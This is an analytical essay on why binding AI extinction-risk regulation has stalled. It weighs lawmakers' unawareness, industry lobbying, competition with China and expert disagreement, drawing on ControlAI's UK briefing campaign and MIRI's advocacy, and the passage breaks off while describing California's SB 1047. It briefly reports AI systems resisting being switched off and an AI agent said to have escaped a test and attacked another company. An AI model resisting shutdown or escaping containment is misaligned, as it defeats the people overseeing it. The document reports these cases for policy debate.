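# Is lawmakers' unawareness or industry opposition the main obstacle to AI-risk regulation?

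## Four explanations for the lack of regulation

Since 2023 many AI researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, have warned that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, a possibility they call extinction risk. The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, which ranks extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No country has banned its development, though *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the US and the UK that would do so.

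Binding regulation imposes legal duties with penalties, unlike companies' voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law impose such duties on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But neither law stops a company from building superintelligence, and the US Congress has passed nothing comparable. ControlAI, a campaign group that began work in October 2023, thinks lawmakers haven't done more mainly because nobody has told them about the danger. Others blame lobbying by AI companies, fear of falling behind China, or real disagreement about the risk.

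The main obstacle here means the one whose removal would most likely produce a binding law. Lawmakers could be unaware of the risk without that being the main obstacle. If companies can block any bill, however well lawmakers understand it, briefing lawmakers will change little. The answer may also depend on the law. A duty to publish a safety plan would take a company some staff time, while an international ban on superintelligence would end its main project.

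### ControlAI's case that lawmakers do not know

*The Direct Institutional Plan* (DIP) sets out ControlAI's strategy in two steps. The first is to draft policies against superintelligence, including a ban on deliberately developing it, prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. The second is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and to convince each of them to take a stance on the policies.

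The plan is based on four stages, in which a campaigner gets a politician's attention with a cold email, explains the situation in a meeting, persuades the politician to care, and then finds something for the politician to do. ControlAI believes most AI policy groups treat persuasion as the hard stage, and so worry about looking respectable and avoid mentioning extinction. It thinks these groups are wrong, because people already want to stay alive and need only the facts.

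Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, say that ControlAI has met lawmakers over 300 times, and that most of the time no one had ever explained extinction risk to the lawmaker, who had also never heard of the CAIS statement. They blame experts who talk about the danger at parties but keep quiet in public, and companies that soften their language. For example, when a US senator supposed that an old warning from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about superhuman AI and the survival of humanity had been about jobs, Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment.

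It is plausible that most lawmakers had not heard the case, but their wish to stay alive does not establish that they will act once they have. A legislator who wants to live may still doubt that superintelligence is coming or that it would be lethal, so the campaigner has to change the legislator's beliefs about AI. ControlAI answers that most people find the danger intuitive and see at once why nobody should build something so powerful without understanding it.

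The group concedes that the action stage is hard, since a representative can do little alone. In the UK, it usually first asks lawmakers to support its campaign statement, a short text that mentions extinction risk and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI. About half of the lawmakers it briefed have agreed.

In 2026, Miotti and colleagues also gave the plan about a 10% chance of securing an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They say in a footnote that these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. The $50 million is also a rough estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere between $30 million and $80 million. That budget would pay for about 18 advocates to brief the US Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. It would also cover copies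 of the British operation in the other G7 countries and around two billion advertising views in the US.

Recent American campaigns over abortion and marijuana cost between $185 million and $400 million. Miotti and colleagues expect to need less because those campaigns were contested, and they see almost no opposition to their own. But opposition is that scarce only among people who already accept the risk. A company can oppose a ban without defending extinction, by saying that the danger is remote or that the bill is badly written.

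The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the claim that awareness is the bottleneck. The authors are confident that $500 million to $1 billion would make every American at least somewhat aware of the issue, yet they put the chance of success at $500 million at only 30%. Their footnote lists further conditions for success, and most of the difficulties in meeting them begin after people have heard the message. The issue must become one of the ten most salient in the US and two or three other major countries (salience is the weight that voters or lawmakers give an issue compared with others). Governments must stay focused on extinction rather than vaguer complaints about AI. China must either join the ban or face a coalition strong enough to deter it.

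### MIRI's turn from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made a related bet in January 2024, when its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would now come first. For about two decades, MIRI had worked mainly on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) explained that MIRI's leaders had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time, and that the public and policymakers had reacted to talk of extinction better than the leaders expected.

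Bourgon's evidence included a US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023, for which *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) set out MIRI's perspective. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the forum by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe. Bourgon found this encouraging. It also counts somewhat against the unawareness explanation, because the person with the most control over the Senate's agenda asked about extinction, yet no binding federal law followed.

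*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), published that May, states the strongest version of this bet, which is that policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they come to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. This goes further than ControlAI's first two stages because MIRI wants lawmakers to understand the danger fully. It expects the usual political bargaining to weaken any bill whose backers do not.

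MIRI's change of course is weak evidence about what blocks legislation, though. Bourgon had called policy work very unlikely to save humanity but thought the alternatives were worse. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the January post, saying that government scientists and regulators had too few solid technical arguments and that MIRI should supply those before giving the public philosophical ones.

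The communications work has since grown. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. An anniversary post by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January. Bourgon testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025 (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). When asked about AI systems that treat being switched off as a barrier to finishing a task, he said that people who think about the future of AI had expected this (transcript on openparliament.ca).

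In the same month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposed a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, while leaving current, safe applications available. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment.

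MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives awareness a large part in ratification, suggesting that ratification "might not be so hard" once the world knows more about the danger. But telling people about a danger does not always convince them that it is real. When MIRI launched a public advertising campaign in November 2026, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign never defined superintelligence or explained why superintelligence would lead to extinction. Viewers would come away believing only that extinction is bad, which they already believed.

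### Industry opposition

A binding law could cost a handful of AI companies a great deal. Everyone would benefit if it prevented a disaster, but nobody would see that benefit. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise much more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Everyone has a lot at stake in avoiding extinction, but voters who think it improbable or far off will behave as though they had little.

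The companies also have the easier task, because a US bill has to get through committees, two chambers and usually a president's or governor's signature, and its opponents need to stop it only once. They can also get the penalties removed and let the bill pass. The companies employ so many of the people who understand frontier models that legislators who want technical advice often ask the firms they mean to regulate.

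If this explanation is right, lawmakers can know all about the danger and still do nothing. Altman, the most prominent executive in the industry, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous.

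This explanation overlaps with ControlAI's. If companies have kept lawmakers unaware by softening their language, then industry is the cause. Unawareness could still be the obstacle in the sense used here if a frank briefing is enough to correct it.

### Competition with China

Altman's stated reason in 2025 was that approval requirements would endanger America's lead in AI, and he and the senators had China in mind as the rival. According to this argument, the country with the most capable AI will gain a large economic and military advantage, and binding rules slow down the companies that obey them. China will not slow down just because the US does. A country that regulates alone would therefore give up its advantage, and someone would still build the dangerous system in a place where that country has no say over its safety.

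Someone who fully accepts that AI poses an extinction risk can still accept every step of this argument. A frightened official might conclude that the US should hurry, so the argument is a serious alternative to the unawareness explanation.

Companies and officials both cite competition with China as a reason to resist AI regulation, including rules far milder than a ban. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that burdensome state laws on American AI companies could benefit China. When *The New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing AI development in a May 2025 interview, he worried that China would not pause too and that Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. That December the president signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that US companies need freedom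 from cumbersome regulation to win the race against the country's adversaries.

ControlAI replies that nobody wins a race to a system that kills everyone, so the interests of the US and China align as long as the risk is significant. Others reply that China is willing to act. MIRI keeps a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, and finds in them a consistent willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI wants a treaty and chose the statements, so the memo is best read as advocacy.

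Events in November 2026 strengthened the reply. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Later that month *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

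This is good evidence against the claim that China will never regulate AI, but much weaker evidence that China would stop short of superintelligence if the US did. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023 and has kept competing. A country can have safety standards and still try to build the most capable models.

People who make the China argument also tend to overlook that it applies only to laws that slow development. A duty to report serious accidents would barely slow it, so fear of China alone cannot explain why a country lacks one.

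### Disagreement about the risk

Lawmakers may also hesitate because well-informed people tell them different things. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest sceptical case. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. New methods have to be turned into products and then adopted, they argue, and adoption is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences and organisations have to change how they work. A laboratory breakthrough therefore takes much longer to turn into power over the world, which gives people time to build in controls.

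Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted parties because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. A lawmaker who has read their work knows about extinction risk and has a reason to vote against a ban. Their argument is mostly about adoption, so the rapid gains in model capabilities since 2025 do not settle whether it is right.

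Another reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They have a commercial interest in AI progress, but they object on grounds of evidence, complaining that the AI safety community offers no standard argument for a critic to test. Erdil was still sceptical in late 2026. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

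Legislators have heard very different forecasts. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating their own research by the end of 2028. Even one expert's estimates can vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

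A person can also accept the risk but dislike the remedy. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to the bill's drafting because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Miotti and colleagues answer that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid extinction that experts can agree on. But according to their footnote, experts agree only that a system cannot kill us if nobody builds it. People can accept that and still think a ban is unnecessary or impossible to enforce.

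Disagreement explains the absence of a ban better than it explains the absence of any rules. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is a sceptical estimate, and most governments would regulate an industry that posed a much smaller risk.

### What each explanation predicts

If unawareness is the obstacle, lawmakers who receive a briefing should act more often than similar lawmakers who do not, even when acting requires some sacrifice, and governments whose leaders understand the risk should legislate. If industry opposition is the obstacle, bills should fail or be weakened even after lawmakers have learned of the danger, especially where companies fight hardest, while rules that companies can accept should pass.

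If fear of China is the obstacle, it should matter most in Washington and for laws that slow AI development. It should matter less in countries that have no hope of leading the AI race, and American resistance should soften if China accepts binding limits first. If the obstacle is disagreement about the risks, a briefing should persuade some lawmakers but not others, depending on which experts they trust, and support for regulation should rise after incidents that resolve part of the disagreement.

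Much of the available evidence fits more than one of these explanations. A governor who vetoes a bill after heavy lobbying may have given in to the companies or may have agreed with them. A lawmaker's signature on a statement may be the first step towards a law, or it may have been easy to give because it required no sacrifice and threatened no company.

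## What happened when lawmakers were briefed

ControlAI has tested its own explanation most fully in the UK. Its advisers began with no contacts in Parliament and relied on cold emails to get meetings, which they usually attended in pairs. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

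By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, according to lgonza and a co-author, although staffers and MPs who saw its statement early on had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Of these supporters, 93 sat in Westminster, split about evenly between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had by then held over 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. About 48.5% of the lawmakers it briefed who did not already support the campaign went on to back the statement.

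The sources give different start dates for the campaign. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, ControlAI dates its systematic briefings to November, and lgonza's comparison starts in December. The campaign gained almost eight supporters a month over the 16 months lgonza counts, or about six a month counting from September.

The published totals suggest that recruitment slowed, although García Martínez also writes that growth stopped being linear after the first 40 or 50 supporters and that the message was spreading "faster and faster". *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 9 December 2025 that the campaign had already passed 100 supporters, so it gained at most 25 in the next five months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" at the end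 of July 2026. Perhaps the most willing lawmakers signed first, or the advisers were busy with the amendment and the bill described below.

ControlAI's work abroad is at an earlier stage. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held several hearings on superintelligence. In the US, with slightly more than one full-time employee, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of over 90 congressional offices. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, put the total across all countries at 279 lawmakers in March 2026 (Andrea, 2026). Lawmakers in both countries are willing to meet, but ControlAI has not published a conversion rate for either.

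### What the conversion rate measures

ControlAI says it approached every lawmaker in the UK. About one in ten of the roughly 1,700 agreed to a meeting, and about half of those then signed. A politician who agrees to discuss extinction with an unfamiliar group is probably more curious or worried about AI than one who ignores the email. García Martínez noticed that meetings were often shaped by the lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child who worked in tech. The 48.5% signing rate therefore covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet, and the rate among the rest is probably lower.

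The conversion rate matters if the aim is a majority. About 46 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons, or 7%, had signed by May. If ControlAI briefed all the others and kept converting 48.5% of them, about half the House would have signed. At a rate of 20%, the total would be about a quarter. Even the lower figure may be optimistic, because roughly a hundred MPs hold government posts and cannot freely support outside campaigns.

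The rate also leaves out people who signed without a briefing. Even if each of the roughly 160 meetings had been with a different lawmaker, a 48.5% rate would mean fewer than 80 supporters, so at least 40 of the 125 must have signed by email, before their meeting began or in some other way. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, but emails from constituents probably account for only five to ten of these supporters. García Martínez says that supporters introduced their colleagues to the campaign, which fits the theory that awareness spreads by itself once enough people have it. But supporters could also recruit colleagues easily if signing took little thought.

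### From signatures to a bill

Supporters soon raised the subject in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable and called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2026). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament).

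The ministers who replied seemed aware of the danger. Lord Leong said in the first debate that advanced AI had become relevant to national security (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 3 February, Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Leong answered that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament).

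In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter of the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs sponsored NC12, and the Commons had not considered it by early May. MPs are free to add their names to an amendment, but at most a quarter of those who signed the statement sponsored this one.

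Sobel went much further on 8 September and introduced a private member's bill, which ControlAI also drafted. Such bills come from individual legislators and rarely become law without government support. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make it a crime, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, to develop AI that can seriously damage national security by bypassing or displacing human authority. It would also restrict precursors to such systems and require the government to seek a global ban.

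Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. Fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service signed. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. But Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which guarantees an MP a short speech but no further debating time. When such a bill comes up at the end of a Friday sitting, a single MP can stop it by shouting "object". Unless the government gave it debating time, the bill had almost no chance of becoming law.

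Lord Goldsmith, who signed the letter, asked the government on the same day what it was discussing with other countries about superintelligence. In its answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the government acknowledged "serious risks" but kept to its policy of having existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. It offered cooperation on research and testing, and did not mention a treaty.

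MPs debated AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a side chamber where no votes may be called (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)). Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru then secured the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main chamber of the Commons, for 19 November 2026, according to Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026). Eleven days after that debate, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). This is much closer to ControlAI's language than the September answer was, but a principle imposes no legal duty.

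It is hard to tell how much of this ControlAI caused. The speeches, the amendment and the bill show its influence, but the change in the Prime Minister's tone could just as easily be a response to events, such as OpenAI's disclosure in July that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. García Martínez also gives some credit to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

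The British government rejected the bill in 2026, although ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office and ministers could describe the risk in public. That is hard to explain if ignorance was the main obstacle. Fifteen former ministers signed the letter, and the campaign's supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. This may be a sign that people with the same information feel freer to ask for a ban once they no longer have to answer for the consequences.

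ControlAI can reply that awareness has to spread through the whole of society before any government will accept the drawbacks of a ban. That may well be right, but in that case ministers lack pressure from other people, and briefing ministers will not create it.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

Lgonza, who gives the most favourable assessment of the campaign, compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns on subjects including climate change, Palestine and the EU referendum. Lgonza concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with about three staff working on Parliament. The other campaigns also had the advantage that people already knew about their issues.

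The authors declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. But they chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns for comparison, which made the test harder.

The result depends a lot on whom one counts. Peers and devolved lawmakers make up nearly two thirds of ControlAI's supporters, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. Here are the rates for MPs alone, worked out from lgonza's figures:

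| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | about 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

By this measure ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two, which is still respectable for a small group with a strange message. The paper also rates the statement as a demanding request, which seems generous. The statement asks the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's policy.

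The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law, the Climate Change Act 2008. The government put a bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign's launch, so a campaign for an unprecedented law can succeed quickly in the UK. But most people already accepted by 2005 that climate change existed, so Friends of the Earth, which ran the campaign, started with the awareness among MPs that ControlAI hopes its briefings will create. It still needed a mass movement, with about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

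### What critics make of the results

In February 2026, when the campaign had 112 supporters, one critic counted about 35 MPs among them, or 5% of the Commons. The critic looked up five of these at random. One of them, Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or comments on issues such as deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres. The critic was not impressed by the total of 35, because a routine motion on AI that month had drawn 33 MPs' signatures. Nor was the critic impressed by the two Lords debates, because the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

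ControlAI replied that the critic had missed the point. It said policy experts had warned that politicians would refuse to discuss extinction, and over a hundred politicians had proved them wrong. This rebuts the experts' warning, but it does not show that ControlAI's method works better than quieter policy work. ControlAI had also suggested that it does, and the critic was mainly disputing that claim.

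Later events have weakened some of the criticism. Sobel has since introduced a bill and Lake has secured a debate in the main chamber, so at least two MPs have put real effort into the issue. The demands in the September letter were also much stronger than those in the statement. If most of the letter's signatories came from the 93 supporters in Westminster, a large majority of those supporters were willing to endorse a criminal ban, and their original signatures meant more than the critic supposed.

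Other critics think signatures are the wrong measure. One distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Information may be enough for the first kind, but the second requires lawmakers to accept a whole view of the world. ControlAI replied that it wants a series of public actions, each harder than the last. This plan is sensible, and the sequence from statement to amendment to bill follows it. But signing a letter in favour of a doomed bill still demands little, because the signatory never has to vote for the ban or defend its effects on jobs and investment.

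A different objection is that people's interests conflict, so informing them could make things worse. Warning powerful people that AI is dangerous also tells them that it is powerful, and early warnings helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments might respond in the same way and start an arms race. ControlAI answered that an entrepreneur and an AI researcher who heard about AI carried on with their usual work, whereas many people take part in a democracy's decisions. It added that superintelligence would not empower whoever built it.

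The British evidence so far offers little support for the fear of a backlash, since the lawmakers who took up the issue asked for restrictions. But that fear is mostly about countries that are leading contenders to build superintelligence, and the UK is not one of them.

### The Center for AI Policy in Washington

The Center for AI Policy, an American nonprofit, tried something similar in Congress before ControlAI did. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, who wrote online as Mass_Driver, was shocked by how little congressional offices knew. García Martínez quotes some examples. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some of Judiciary Committee members, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One member of the House did not know that people cannot readily interpret the inner workings of large language models. An official in another office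 asked what a data centre was.

These stories support ControlAI's claim that lawmakers lack information, though they come from an advocate who was arguing for more advocacy. They also concern different kinds of ignorance. A lawmaker who hears about the gap in the whistleblower laws can try to fix it, and Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chair, introduced a bill to do so in May 2025. But no member of Congress introduced the centre's 2024 model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a federal office to license the most capable AI systems.

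The centre closed in the spring of 2025 because it had run out of money, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a longer campaign would have found a sponsor. Green-Lowe thought the core problem was the "bad private incentives" of AI developers rather than ignorance. He wanted more advocates because he thought only policymakers could correct those incentives.

### Experiments on legislators

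Neither group compared the lawmakers it briefed with similar lawmakers it had not briefed. ControlAI could do this with little extra work. It cannot meet everyone at once, so in each new country it could choose at random whom to approach first, then compare the actions of lawmakers it approached early with those of lawmakers it approached later. Political scientists have run similar experiments in US state legislatures, with mixed results.

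The study closest to this subject is by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with an AI think tank in 2021 to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and others received a plainer message about the think tank. The story and the expert information engaged offices about equally well, and both did better than the plainer message. This is encouraging for ControlAI's first two stages, getting attention and giving information. But the researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on links, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

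In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer randomly assigned members of a state legislature to receive briefings on particular bills. The briefings made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills, which is good evidence that a briefing can cause a legislator to take a public position. Co-sponsoring a bill is a bigger commitment than signing a statement, but it is still far short of passing a law.

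In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four later experiments in two state legislatures. This time, lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support for bills in any of them. Most legislators may already have had a view on those bills, or known where their party stood. Extinction risk is new to many legislators, so a first briefing could matter more. If so, briefings should become less effective as the parties take sides.

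Better surveys of lawmakers would help too. ControlAI's evidence that politicians have not heard of extinction risk is its staff's recollections of meetings with the minority who accepted. British MPs can now read about AI risk without ControlAI. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published in October 2026, tells them that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

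Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A majority supported government oversight of AI, even though many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Republican support grew between the two surveys. The surveys covered local officials and AI in general, so they cannot show what members of Congress think about superintelligence.

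## What stopped or weakened particular bills

The UK, California and the European Union have each tried to put binding rules on frontier AI. The leaders who dropped, vetoed or weakened those rules had already heard that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so their decisions help show what can stop a law once lawmakers know about the danger.

### The UK's promised bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won the election that July. The King's Speech later that month, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but none of the bills announced with it dealt with AI.

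Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, said in November 2024 that an AI law would come within a year. In March 2025 a junior minister promised a consultation "in due course". According to the House of Lords Library, *The Guardian* reported in June that ministers had given up on a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told MPs in December that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one big bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, one of the 37 would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

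Ministers knew about the risk throughout. In 2023 the previous government hosted the first international AI safety summit and founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangers including loss of human control. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control and said it would be "reckless" to ignore their potential for harm. That December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer to the UK Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

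Narayan went further at a hearing on 8 July 2026, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, read out a government report's warning that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan replied that this scenario was unlikely, but that its impact would be so high that he took it very seriously. He called the risks of AI "the single most important set of risks for our country".

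A lack of briefings can't explain this history, because Labour made its promise about three months before ControlAI's first briefing and backed away from it while the campaign was gaining supporters.

Growth policy explains part of the retreat. In January 2026 a technology minister, Liz Lloyd, told peers that the best way to protect the UK was to become a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Five days later a peer asked whether the UK might copy California's requirement that developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk. Lord Leong replied by talking about investment in AI and a plan to give 10 million people AI skills (Parallel Parliament transcript). The promised law would have applied to only a handful of companies, most of them American, but ministers wanted those companies to build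 data centres in Britain.

Ministers also wanted to stay close to Washington. *The Guardian*, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2025 that they had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas but were holding it back to align with the new Trump administration. The timing fits that account. That same month, the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

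The dispute over copyright is a weaker explanation. In 2025 peers fought the government over whether AI companies could train models on creative work without permission, and ministers planned to deal with copyright in the comprehensive bill. But ministers chose to combine the two subjects. They could have passed a short bill on the most powerful models without settling copyright.

By the autumn of 2026 Narayan was citing copyright as a reason not to have a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his claim that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because training a frontier language model there would break copyright law and the country lacked the data centres and energy anyway. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is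 a much weaker restriction than a criminal ban.

Since the summer of 2026, ministers have relied more on the argument that Britain could lose access to American models if it passed a law. Narayan told the July hearing that AISI could test models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release because the companies valued its expertise, and that to his knowledge no country outside the US had such access by law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, more bluntly rejected a legal duty to have frontier models tested before release, because Britain might lose the models.

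If this is the real reason, the companies have power that doesn't depend on lobbying or threats, as long as ministers expect them to withdraw. The US government has the same power, and the chair of the July hearing complained that the US had recently delayed British access to some advanced models.

The danger may be smaller than ministers suggest. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU figure is only four percentage points higher, even though the EU has had binding rules for these models since 2025. But these figures cover ordinary releases, and companies might be quicker to withdraw the early access that AISI needs.

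The government's conduct also fits badly with Reynolds's argument. Leong had said in February that the government would "legislate where necessary", and Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, used almost the same words on 12 October. On the same day Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that ministers were considering how the cyber security bill, which Sobel's group had tried to amend, could protect against loss of control. The government then proposed a new clause. According to Smith, who criticised it, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. It could apply to developers whose models essential services use. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

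In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), which had questioned Narayan, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any legal power to see models before release or to halt their deployment. Twelve days later the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20 and offered companies AISI's help with testing, but it did not announce a frontier AI bill.

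### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed a strong bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

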